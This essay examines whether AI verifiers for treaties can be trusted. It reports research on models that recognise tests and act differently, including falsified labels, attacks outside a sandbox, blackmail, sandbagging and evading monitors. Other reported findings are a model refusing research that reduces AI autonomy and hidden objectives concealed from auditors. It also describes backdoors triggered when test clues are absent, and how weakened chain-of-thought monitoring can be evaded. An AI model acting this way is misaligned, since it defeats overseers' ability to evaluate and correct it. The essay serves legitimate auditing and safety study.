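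A model's written reasoning does not always show that it has recognized a test. Apollo Research reports that when Anthropic examined the internal workings of its model Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model had recognized a test without saying so in 6.5 percent of cases, while the model mentioned a test in only 0.8 percent.

This has already affected outside evaluators. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluator declining an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

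Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one test Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 percent. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested and the time available was short.

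OpenAI also tested Astra by replaying 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the last step, then had Astra complete that step while another AI model simulated the computer's responses. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found none in the most severe category for either model. By the 3/*n* rule, the most severe misbehaviour probably occurs in fewer than about one in 18,000 tasks, but this estimate applies only to similar tasks and to misbehaviour the monitor can recognise. Astra's reasoning still showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had shown such signs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol.

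Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment, and in 60 of 499 runs it attacked software projects outside the exercise. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated. UK AISI did not know whether Astra would have attacked real targets and was running further experiments to find out.

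None of these studies tested a treaty verifier. A model that reads a record and answers with one of two words has far fewer ways to misbehave than a coding assistant with network access, but its opinions could still affect its answers. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research that would reduce the autonomy of AI models. A verifier for an AI agreement would read records of that kind of research.

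A rival could also deliberately train a verifier to recognise tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. A rival who did this would not need a secret 40-bit pattern, because the absence of test clues would be the trigger. Realistic trials are a good defence here, since a verifier that cannot tell a trial from real use has to behave the same way in both. They don't help against the secret pattern, because the host can leave it out of every trial case, however realistic.

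The parties also cannot avoid the problem by choosing the other country's model. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Chinese models can detect tests too. Running more tests of the same kind would not measure the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use either. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that test scores alone cannot identify this gap.

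### The dispute over access

People who audit commercial AI systems have argued about black-box testing for years. In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's draft AI law, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated in 2024. At the time, outside audits of the most advanced models relied mainly on black-box access.

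Casper and colleagues argued that testers cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses usually miss jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors. Black-box testers also can't study parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks harmful answers, they cannot see the model's unfiltered answers. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have the weights, the ability to retrain the model, and information about its development, including its training data and the developer's internal test results.

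*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later the same year, gave more weight to what black-box tests can do. It treated them as the minimum for a useful audit, noted that they avoid some of the risks of deeper access, such as leaking a company's secrets, and discussed when auditors need more access. The host in a treaty also fears that its secrets will leak.

The evidence on test recognition has since strengthened Casper and colleagues' argument. In May 2026 Apollo Research argued that evaluators should assume that test recognition is always present and materially affects black-box results. Apollo, whose business is evaluating models, would benefit from the access it asks for, and the mixed experimental results don't support "always". But Apollo's o3 experiment does show what black-box testers miss, because they could not have edited the model's reasoning to see whether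 its behaviour changed.

In these audits, companies can withhold their weights from the auditors, but both parties to a treaty could hold a copy of the verifier. The inspecting party could then test it at home for as long as it liked, without the host watching. Whether it could also learn enough from the weights themselves is a separate question.

Black-box validation can remove most doubts about competence. If a verifier makes mistakes on long records, or raises false alarms about one country's programming style, a few thousand varied cases from both sides will probably expose the problem and give the negotiators an error rate. Validation can't remove the suspicion that someone planted a fault, because whoever planted it also chooses when it appears. The radiologist's record is convincing partly because the hospital's rivals did not train her. Before relying on a verifier's record, a government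 would need some other reason to believe that its rival had not tampered with the training.

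## Narrow verifiers that are readable or formally proved

A government that suspects its rival of planting a fault in a verifier could insist on one that its own experts can check completely. According to Premise 4, such a verifier would be too simple for the most important treaty questions. One reply is that a treaty could replace a single general verifier with several narrow ones that each answer one question, such as whether a job used more chips than its operator declared. Engineers can write the rules of a narrow verifier by hand, train a model that people can read, or train a small neural network and prove mathematically that it behaves as the treaty requires.

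### Rules and scores that people can read

Suppose a hand-written rule in the data-centre agreement flags any job that uses more than 10,000 chip-hours. Both sides can read the rule and see that a host could evade it by splitting a forbidden job of 40,000 chip-hours into five jobs of 8,000. A second rule could add up all of one user's jobs, but the host could then register five users. Each new rule closes only a gap that someone has thought of. Still, the inspecting party can work out from the rules which gaps remain.

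Training can also produce readable rules from examples, such as a score sheet. A job might get 3 points for overrunning its declared chip-hours, 2 if its training data differ from the declared data, 2 if the operator changed the code after declaring it, and 1 if it ran on the wrong chips. A score of 4 or more means "investigate". Four yes-or-no questions have only 16 combinations of answers, so each side can write them all out and see that nine lead to an investigation.

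Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people should design readable models for important decisions instead of building black boxes and then trying to explain them. She gave possible uses in criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. An explanation of a black box is usually a simpler model that imitates it, and the two disagree on some inputs. This disagreement matters more in a treaty, because a host can search for forbidden records among those inputs, even if they are only 1 percent of all records.

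*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that it is unclear whether anyone ever needs a black box for a high-stakes decision, and that most people who use machine learning do not even try to build a readable model. This is a fair challenge to premise 4, since governments might assume that only a large network will work. But the score sheet works because someone has already reduced each job to four answers. The log does not record whether a job's code is for repairing security flaws or exploiting them, so something else would have to read the code before the score sheet could be used.

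### Language models with most connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make networks that read code easier to inspect. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

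They then set the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they deleted as much of the network as they could while it still performed well. The part that remained, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent part of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

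The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's number to the end, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. When the researchers deleted the small circuits and left the rest of the network intact, the models did much worse at the tasks.

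Reading a circuit can also expose a fault that tests might miss. One model decides whether to close a list with one square bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1. Among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as a single bracket among 20, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then confirmed it. Long nested lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

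The researchers needed about a day of manual work to understand each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect such models never to match the most advanced ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. A treaty party would want an explanation for all of them, because a rival could put a hidden switch among the unexplained ones. The parties could instead keep only a circuit that both had read and delete everything else, but a verification circuit would have to judge what a training run is for, which is far harder than choosing a quotation mark.

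### Proving a property step by step

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program or network meets a stated property on every input in a stated range, without anyone having to read the weights or explain what each unit does. If it worked on large networks, premise 3 would be false, at least for the properties the parties had proved.

A network with two units is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it receives the chip-hours measured for a job, *x*₁, and the chip-hours declared, *x*₂, both in thousands, and gives the job a suspicion score:

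*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.5 ReLU(*x*₂)

ReLU is the usual name for the rule that turns a negative total into zero.

The parties first state a property, for example that the score must exceed 0.55, the level at which the verifier outputs "investigate". They also state the range of inputs, here *x*₁ from 0.9 to 1.1 and *x*₂ from 0.4 to 0.6, which describes jobs that used about twice as much computing as their operators declared. The range contains infinitely many pairs of numbers, so no finite set of tests could cover it.

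A proof tool then calculates bounds, starting with the inputs and moving through the network. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ ranges from 0.3, when *x*₁ is 0.9 and *x*₂ is 0.6, to 0.7, when *x*₁ is 1.1 and *x*₂ is 0.4. The second unit's output is between 0.4 and 0.6, and half of that is between 0.2 and 0.3. Adding the two ranges gives a score between 0.5 and 1.0. Since 0.5 is below 0.55, this calculation does not prove the property.

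The property is nevertheless true. Both units stay on throughout the input range, so the formula simplifies to *y* = *x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂, which runs from 0.6 to 0.9. The bounds were too loose because the calculation let *x*₂ be 0.6 in the first unit and 0.4 in the second at the same time.

The tool can tighten the bounds by splitting the range. If *x*₂ is between 0.4 and 0.5, the first unit gives at least 0.4 and the second adds at least 0.2, so the score is at least 0.6. If *x*₂ is between 0.5 and 0.6, the two minimums are 0.3 and 0.25. They add up to 0.55, but the score must be above 0.55, so the tool splits this piece at *x*₂ = 0.55. The lower bounds are now 0.6 for one half and 0.575 for the other. The score is therefore above 0.55 on every piece, which completes the proof.

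A tool can also carry formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. The formulas preserve the fact that both terms depend on *x*₂, so the tool can find the true minimum of 0.6 without splitting. Larger networks are harder because many units may be on for some inputs in the range and off for others. The tool can approximate such a unit or treat "on" and "off" as separate cases, but each unit it splits can double the number of cases. If a property is false, the tool looks for an input that violates it. For example, the claim that the score always exceeds 0.65 fails when *x*₁ is 0.9 and *x*₂ is 0.6.

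### What proof tools can handle

Research groups compare their tools every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest round, whose organisers presented the results in July 2026. The regular contest had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solved a problem by proving the property or by finding an input that broke it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 93.8 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on some of the problem sets were:

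| Networks | Learned numbers | Property | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | advice meets safety rules in stated situations | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | label stays the same throughout a box around a sentence | 1,080 | 100% |
| Database and video-streaming software | 33,000–37 million | errors stay within limits; larger inputs give larger outputs | 194 | 100% |
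| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | label survives small changes to pixels | 200 | 80% |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | label survives changes to selected pixels | 18 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | label survives tiny changes to pixels | 200 | 61.5% |

The aircraft problems show how fast the methods have improved. When researchers first published them, the tools took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

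The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the calculation almost fixed. Transformers are harder partly because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and bounds on products loosen quickly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that complete methods, which can in principle settle any problem, scale poorly to attention layers. One of its demonstrations used a transformer with 1,218 learned numbers. This is a problem for the data-centre agreement, because any current model that can read code would almost certainly be a large transformer.

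The percentages would have been higher on an unfiltered set, because the people who proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer problems left out those that a basic method could prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. But the proposers had also removed the problems for which they found counterexamples, so this set would rarely expose a false proof. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the contest.

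Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner had one and the fourth-placed tool had 94. A treaty party relying on a proof would therefore have to trust the tool that produced it, making the tool part of the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for anyone to trust the result. The second-placed tool had no incorrect answers, even though an AI coding assistant had written it in two months. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

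Rounding is a further difficulty because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but chips round their results, and two chips may round differently. The organisers gave a tool full points for a claimed counterexample that, in their own calculation, fell short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, because the tool's arithmetic might have differed slightly from theirs. They did not count such a case as evidence against a tool that had claimed a proof. Treaty parties would need to leave a comfortable margin for rounding or prove the property for the exact arithmetic of the chip in use.

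Making a network's behaviour easier to prove can also make the network less accurate. The competition included image classifiers that researchers had trained to be provable. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, one network labelled 83.5 percent of the pictures correctly. For 66 percent, a tool could also prove that the label would stay the same under any change of up to 2 steps, on a scale of 255, in each pixel value. When the researchers trained the same type of network to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, it labelled 57.2 percent correctly, and the tool could prove that the label would withstand those changes for only 35.5 percent.

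The sentence classifiers come closest to the task of reading a data-centre record. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to decide, for example, whether the writer is asking if a chatbot is human. The proposers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The property to be proved was that every point in the box gets the same label. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662, though a counterexample need not correspond to a real sentence. The proofs do not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a host could word a record so that it fell outside every box.

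### Using an understanding of a network to shorten the proof

Proof tools normally use no information about how a network does its job. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether using such information could reduce the computation a proof needs. They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Testing all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and shows that the models are right 99.92 percent of the time on average.

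The researchers then worked out how the models find the answer. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and the model copies whatever gets the most weight. If the input contains a 13 and a 10, the 13 gets about 41 times as much weight. A proof therefore does not need to try every input, because a model that is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers in each, must also be right on the more complicated ones built from them. A proof based on this took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than trying every input, and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3 percent.

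Shorter proofs gave much weaker guarantees. Some used only about 2²¹ operations, but the best of these guaranteed just 70 percent, and others guaranteed almost nothing. To save work, these proofs replace parts of the network with simplified versions and must assume the worst case for the remaining errors. If each of ten steps could be 10 percent too high, the result could be 2.6 times the true value, even though in practice most of the errors would cancel out.

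The method works well on longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train the language model GPT-3. The proof based on an understanding of the model took less than two minutes and guaranteed at least 88.4 percent accuracy. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method can work on larger models. Other researchers have since applied it to small transformers that do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock face). According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck is that people have had to write each proof by hand. To apply the method to a larger network, someone would also have to understand that network first.

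With compact proofs, an inspecting party could accept a rival host's explanation of a network without trusting it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents these proofs as a way to grade explanations, because a better explanation gives a tighter guarantee or a shorter proof. A wrong explanation can produce a weak guarantee but not a false one, since the argument holds for any set of weights.

However, the guarantee is an average, and a host chooses the inputs. An accuracy of 95.3 percent over 16.8 million inputs allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers. A backdoor needs just one wrong answer, so only a guarantee of 100 percent accuracy would rule it out.

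### Stating the property

A proof covers only the property that somebody has stated, but in the warhead example the parties can state some useful ones. Suppose a dishonest host has trained the Chinese researchers' network to accept any object behind one particular arrangement of rods. The parties could use a tool to try to prove that the network rejects every pattern of detector counts whose total is below an agreed threshold. The proof would cover every arrangement, including the one the host chose. It might be hard to obtain, because hundreds of counts could vary widely at once, whereas most competition problems allow small changes or have few inputs.

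But a sum is enough for that property. The network is meant to recognise genuine warheads of different designs, and being genuine is not a property of the detector counts. To prove that the network accepts only genuine warheads, the parties would need a mathematical description of how the uranium, the wall and the detectors produce the counts. Any error in that description would carry over into the proof.

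The data-centre example is harder because "this record shows a forbidden computation" has no agreed formal statement, and diplomats may have left the treaty's wording vague to reach agreement. A full definition would have to sort every possible record into allowed and forbidden. If the negotiators could write one that a computer could apply, they could usually run it as the verifier and would not need the network.

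An AI model could translate the treaty's words into formal logic, but it might get their meaning wrong. Suppose the treaty forbids training a model to attack foreign networks, and the translation reads "no job with the declared purpose 'attack' may run". The sentence is well formed and a tool could prove that a data centre obeys it, but the host writes the declared purposes and could give a forbidden job a different one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations into formal language tend to be grammatical but often have the wrong meaning, so a proof based on one can give false assurance.

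Supporters of formal methods set out a broader programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It calls for a mathematical model of the world that the AI system affects, a formal specification of acceptable effects, and a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within that model. Above certain levels of risk, developers would have to supply the evidence. The guarantee does not have to be absolute, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes systems that meet their specification with a guaranteed probability.

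The programme in effect proposes to write the missing definition, but there are reasons to doubt that this will succeed for the hardest questions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out that writing a correct specification is error-prone, and that a program which meets a correct one can still act unsafely if it has wrong information about the world. The Singapore document, which supports research of this kind, accepts that formal world models remain difficult to build. It also describes turning what a network has learned into verified code, and illustrates the limits with a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises his mother the way he does. Comparing chip-hours with a declaration is like steering the rocket, but judging the purpose of a training run is more like recognising a face.

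The programme is more useful for a treaty if the host bears the burden of proof, because the parties can then define a class of clearly permitted jobs without having to define forbidden ones. The class might be jobs that run an approved model without changing its weights. Both conditions are precise, and together they rule out further training. Jobs outside the class would go to human inspectors. If 90 percent of a site's 10,000 monthly jobs qualified, the inspectors would still have 1,000 to examine, probably including most of the new research.

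The parties could also prove things about the verifier's behaviour without defining a forbidden computation. They might require that a higher chip-hour measurement never makes a job look less suspicious. This would stop a host from getting a flagged record through by raising the last few digits of its chip-hour figures to spell out a secret pattern. Some of the database problems in the competition required proving a property of this kind, and the winner proved all of them. A backdoor triggered by the order of the functions in a job's code would be harder to exclude, because changing the order can change what a program does, and an honest verifier may have to take the order into account.

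## Whether interpretability and audits could certify a large verifier

Proof tools still struggle with small transformers, let alone a model that can read a data centre's code. Interpretability researchers offer a different reply to premise 3, the claim that a party can inspect only simple verifiers. They try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings.

Most of these methods examine activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes an input. Unlike the weights, activations differ from record to record. Each layer of a large language model produces several thousand of them for every token. Anyone with the weights can calculate them all, but interpreting them is hard.

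### Ways to read activations

A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that researchers fit to a model's activations on labelled examples. Suppose a layer produced two numbers per record: 3 and 1 or 4 and 2 for forbidden records, and 1 and 3 or 2 and 4 for lawful ones. Subtracting the second number from the first would give 2 for every forbidden record and −2 for every lawful one. An inspecting party could use such a probe to look for a verifier that answers "consistent" when the probe classifies the record as forbidden.

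Gurnee and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that each probe measures one concept, which the researcher has to choose in advance. An inspector would therefore have to think of a fault before training a probe to find it. Gurnee and colleagues also note that a probe may detect information the network encodes but does not use.

Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem. They are small networks that learn to express a layer's activations as the sum of a few "features" from a long list. Someone then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature might respond to discussions of regulation and another to computer bugs. The list can have gaps, however, and an inspector cannot tell from the list alone whether it is missing a feature that matters.

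Circuit tracing estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the final answer, and draws the result as a diagram. This could show an inspector why a verifier answered "consistent" for one record, but each diagram covers only one input, and the host will submit others.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, which needs less compute. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the score of every token the model might output, immediately or later, and average these effects over 1,000 ordinary prompts. They then multiply new activations by these averages and list the tokens with the highest scores. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with average effects of 3 and 1 on the score for "fake", and 1 and −1 on the score for "code". Activations of 0.2 and 0.5 would give "fake" a score of 3 ×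 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.1 and "code" a score of 1 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.3, so "fake" would rank higher.

They tried the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an executive. While the model was still reading the emails, the lists included "leverage" and "scandal", along with "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the parts of the activations that correspond to words such as "fake". After that, the model described the scenario as a test in its reasoning in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The lens had therefore found something that influenced the model's behaviour.

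Gurnee and colleagues also examined models in which other researchers had planted faults. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it was asked for an ordinary program to check credit-card numbers, the lens's word lists included "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". The lens showed no sign of the fault on prompts that did not involve coding, so an inspector who tried only those would have missed it.

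*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a second model, which had learned in training to please the automated graders that developers use to score responses. The model exploited the graders' supposed biases, for example by recommending bottled water, and concealed that it was doing so. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", while neither word ever appeared for a clean model. This is impressive, but the researchers knew the hidden objective when they chose which words to count. An inspector who did not know it would have had to notice the two words among others such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

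Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching these lists would catch every dangerous plan. A plan may involve a concept that has no single-token name, and the lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers also found that a model can carry out well-practised computations without leaving any trace in the lists, and a harmful habit could also leave none. This last possibility should worry a treaty party most, because a backdoor that makes the model answer "consistent" when it sees a certain pattern may need no more deliberation than completing a familiar phrase.

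### Explanations written by another model

Word lists can't express a sentence such as "the user is probably a native Russian speaker". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to write such sentences. They started with two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy described an activation in words, and the other tried to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewarded the first copy when the second's reconstruction was accurate. By the end, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

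Researchers have already used the method to find a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The explanations suggested that the model had wrongly inferred from small cues that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

The explanations also contain false statements. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on 40 conversations in which a scoring model compared the true account of an activation with eight alternatives. When the alternatives described other activations, the model picked the true account in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four false claims, it picked the true account only 56 to 64 percent of the time, compared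 with 50 percent for guessing. A reader can therefore tell which activation a text describes, but has little way to judge whether a particular sentence in it is true. A treaty dispute might depend on one sentence, such as "the record appears to describe an attack tool".

More training alone doesn't fix this. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training with the standard method made explanations more useful for predicting what a model would do but also increased unsupported details. A different training signal kept the gain in usefulness and limited the increase in unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made explanations more accurate by rewarding true claims during a short final phase of training. When they used the reward throughout training,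 the explanations became vague.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether explanations could reveal why a model had made a mistake. They showed the language model Qwen3-8B a series of 30 questions with a black square beside the right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If the model got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the square to see whether the square had caused the error. A judge then tried to work out the cause from an explanation of the model's activations. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and most of the researchers' improvements to the method did not affect the scores. They cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which several ways of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. An inspecting party similarly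 has to determine whether the verifier would have given a different answer if the record had contained some other pattern.

Explaining every token of a long record also takes a lot of compute. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), a study of 4.7 million explanations, found that on three of four datasets auditors could explain just 5 percent of positions and be almost as likely to find an explanation that mentioned the threat as if they had explained every position. This helps an auditor who needs one sign of trouble more than someone who has to vouch for the other 95 percent.

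The explaining model is also hard to trust because it starts as a copy of the model it is used to examine. A party that audited a rival's verifier this way would also copy anything the rival had planted, and would rely on a second large network that nobody can fully inspect. The Jacobian lens is better in this respect because anyone with the weights can calculate it without training another model.

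### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Reading it requires no special tools, but it is part of the model's output, so it can omit whatever determined the answer.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought has become a weaker check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking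 reasoning, but still concluded that developers need ways to audit models that go beyond the chain of thought.

OpenAI treats these findings as a warning about adversarial conditions because most came from tests in which its staff told the model to hide. A government that relies on a verifier its rival helped train has to assume such conditions from the start.

Several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, had anticipated some of this. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, they co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. The design of future models could weaken it further. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture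 alarms* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, says he worries less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

Under a treaty, the host would also object to anyone reading the verifier's reasoning, because reasoning about a secret training run would repeat details of the run. The host could not let that text leave the building, so the parties would need another program inside the facility to read it, and both would have to trust that program too. The inspecting party could still read as much reasoning as it liked during trials on invented records.

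### Hunting for planted faults

Researchers can measure how well auditors work by planting a fault in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues did this with their grader-pleasing model and four teams. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed. The experiment suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams are too few to establish a success rate, and no team can repeat the test once it knows the answer.

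AI agents can play the auditing game repeatedly. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data found the same objective in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. The success rate rose to 42 percent when many agents worked in parallel and Anthropic pooled their findings. Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agents, so they may do worse on new problems. Another agent held hundreds of conversations with models and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave agents model-written explanations of the activations of the model used in the game. These agents did better than the alternatives and could succeed without the training data, which would help an inspecting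 party if the host refused to share it.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, using one of two methods to plant the behaviour and one of two to train the model not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any of them was right.

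| What the agent could use, in addition to chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the model to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
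| Changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the weights. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with stronger training not to confess. In the hardest group, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

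These results probably understate what auditors can do now. Sheshadri and colleagues published them before the Jacobian lens and the model-written explanations described above, and Haiku 4.5 was a small model even then. But they also point out that brief training on one behaviour tends to leave readable traces. A fault that a rival had spread through the whole of training might be harder to find.

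Two of the planted behaviours resemble what a treaty party would fear. In one, the model subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. In the other, it gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everybody else normally. The agent rarely found this second behaviour through chat, and none of the tools that used activations helped. When the agent got the model to write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users who said they worked for Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. An inspector might use a similar method to expose a verifier that favours one government.

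The benchmark provides little evidence about false alarms. An attempt could count as successful despite nine wrong accusations, and all 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the scores do not show how often an agent would accuse a clean one. False alarms are a concern because the models that the researchers had altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, which misled the agent. They are also more serious in treaty verification, because a government that raises one accuses its rival of sabotaging a treaty, whereas a company can investigate quietly.

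### What a rival would ask for

A company's safety team does useful work whenever it finds a problem, because the company can fix it. A state that relies on a verifier built partly by its rival also needs to know whether an audit missed anything, and Anthropic lists the question "Did our audit catch everything?" as an unsolved difficulty.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival planted a fault, and its auditors find nothing. If the audit would have caught a fault 58 percent of the time and never raises false alarms, the chance falls to about 10 percent. If it would have caught only 22 percent of faults, the chance falls to 16 percent. To bring the chance below 1 percent, the audit would have to catch about 96 percent of planted faults. These estimates are too favorable to the auditors because they use an average detection rate, while the rival can choose a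 fault that audits often miss. For example, the agent with plain chat found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64.

A government that wanted to certify a rival's verifier for its own use would first need the weights. Some capable models have public weights, including the Llama and Qwen models in these experiments, which Meta and Alibaba published. The strongest models are trade secrets, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that cooperation on safety research could give a rival strategic capabilities or expose sensitive information. The parties might have to use a weaker model that neither minds sharing.

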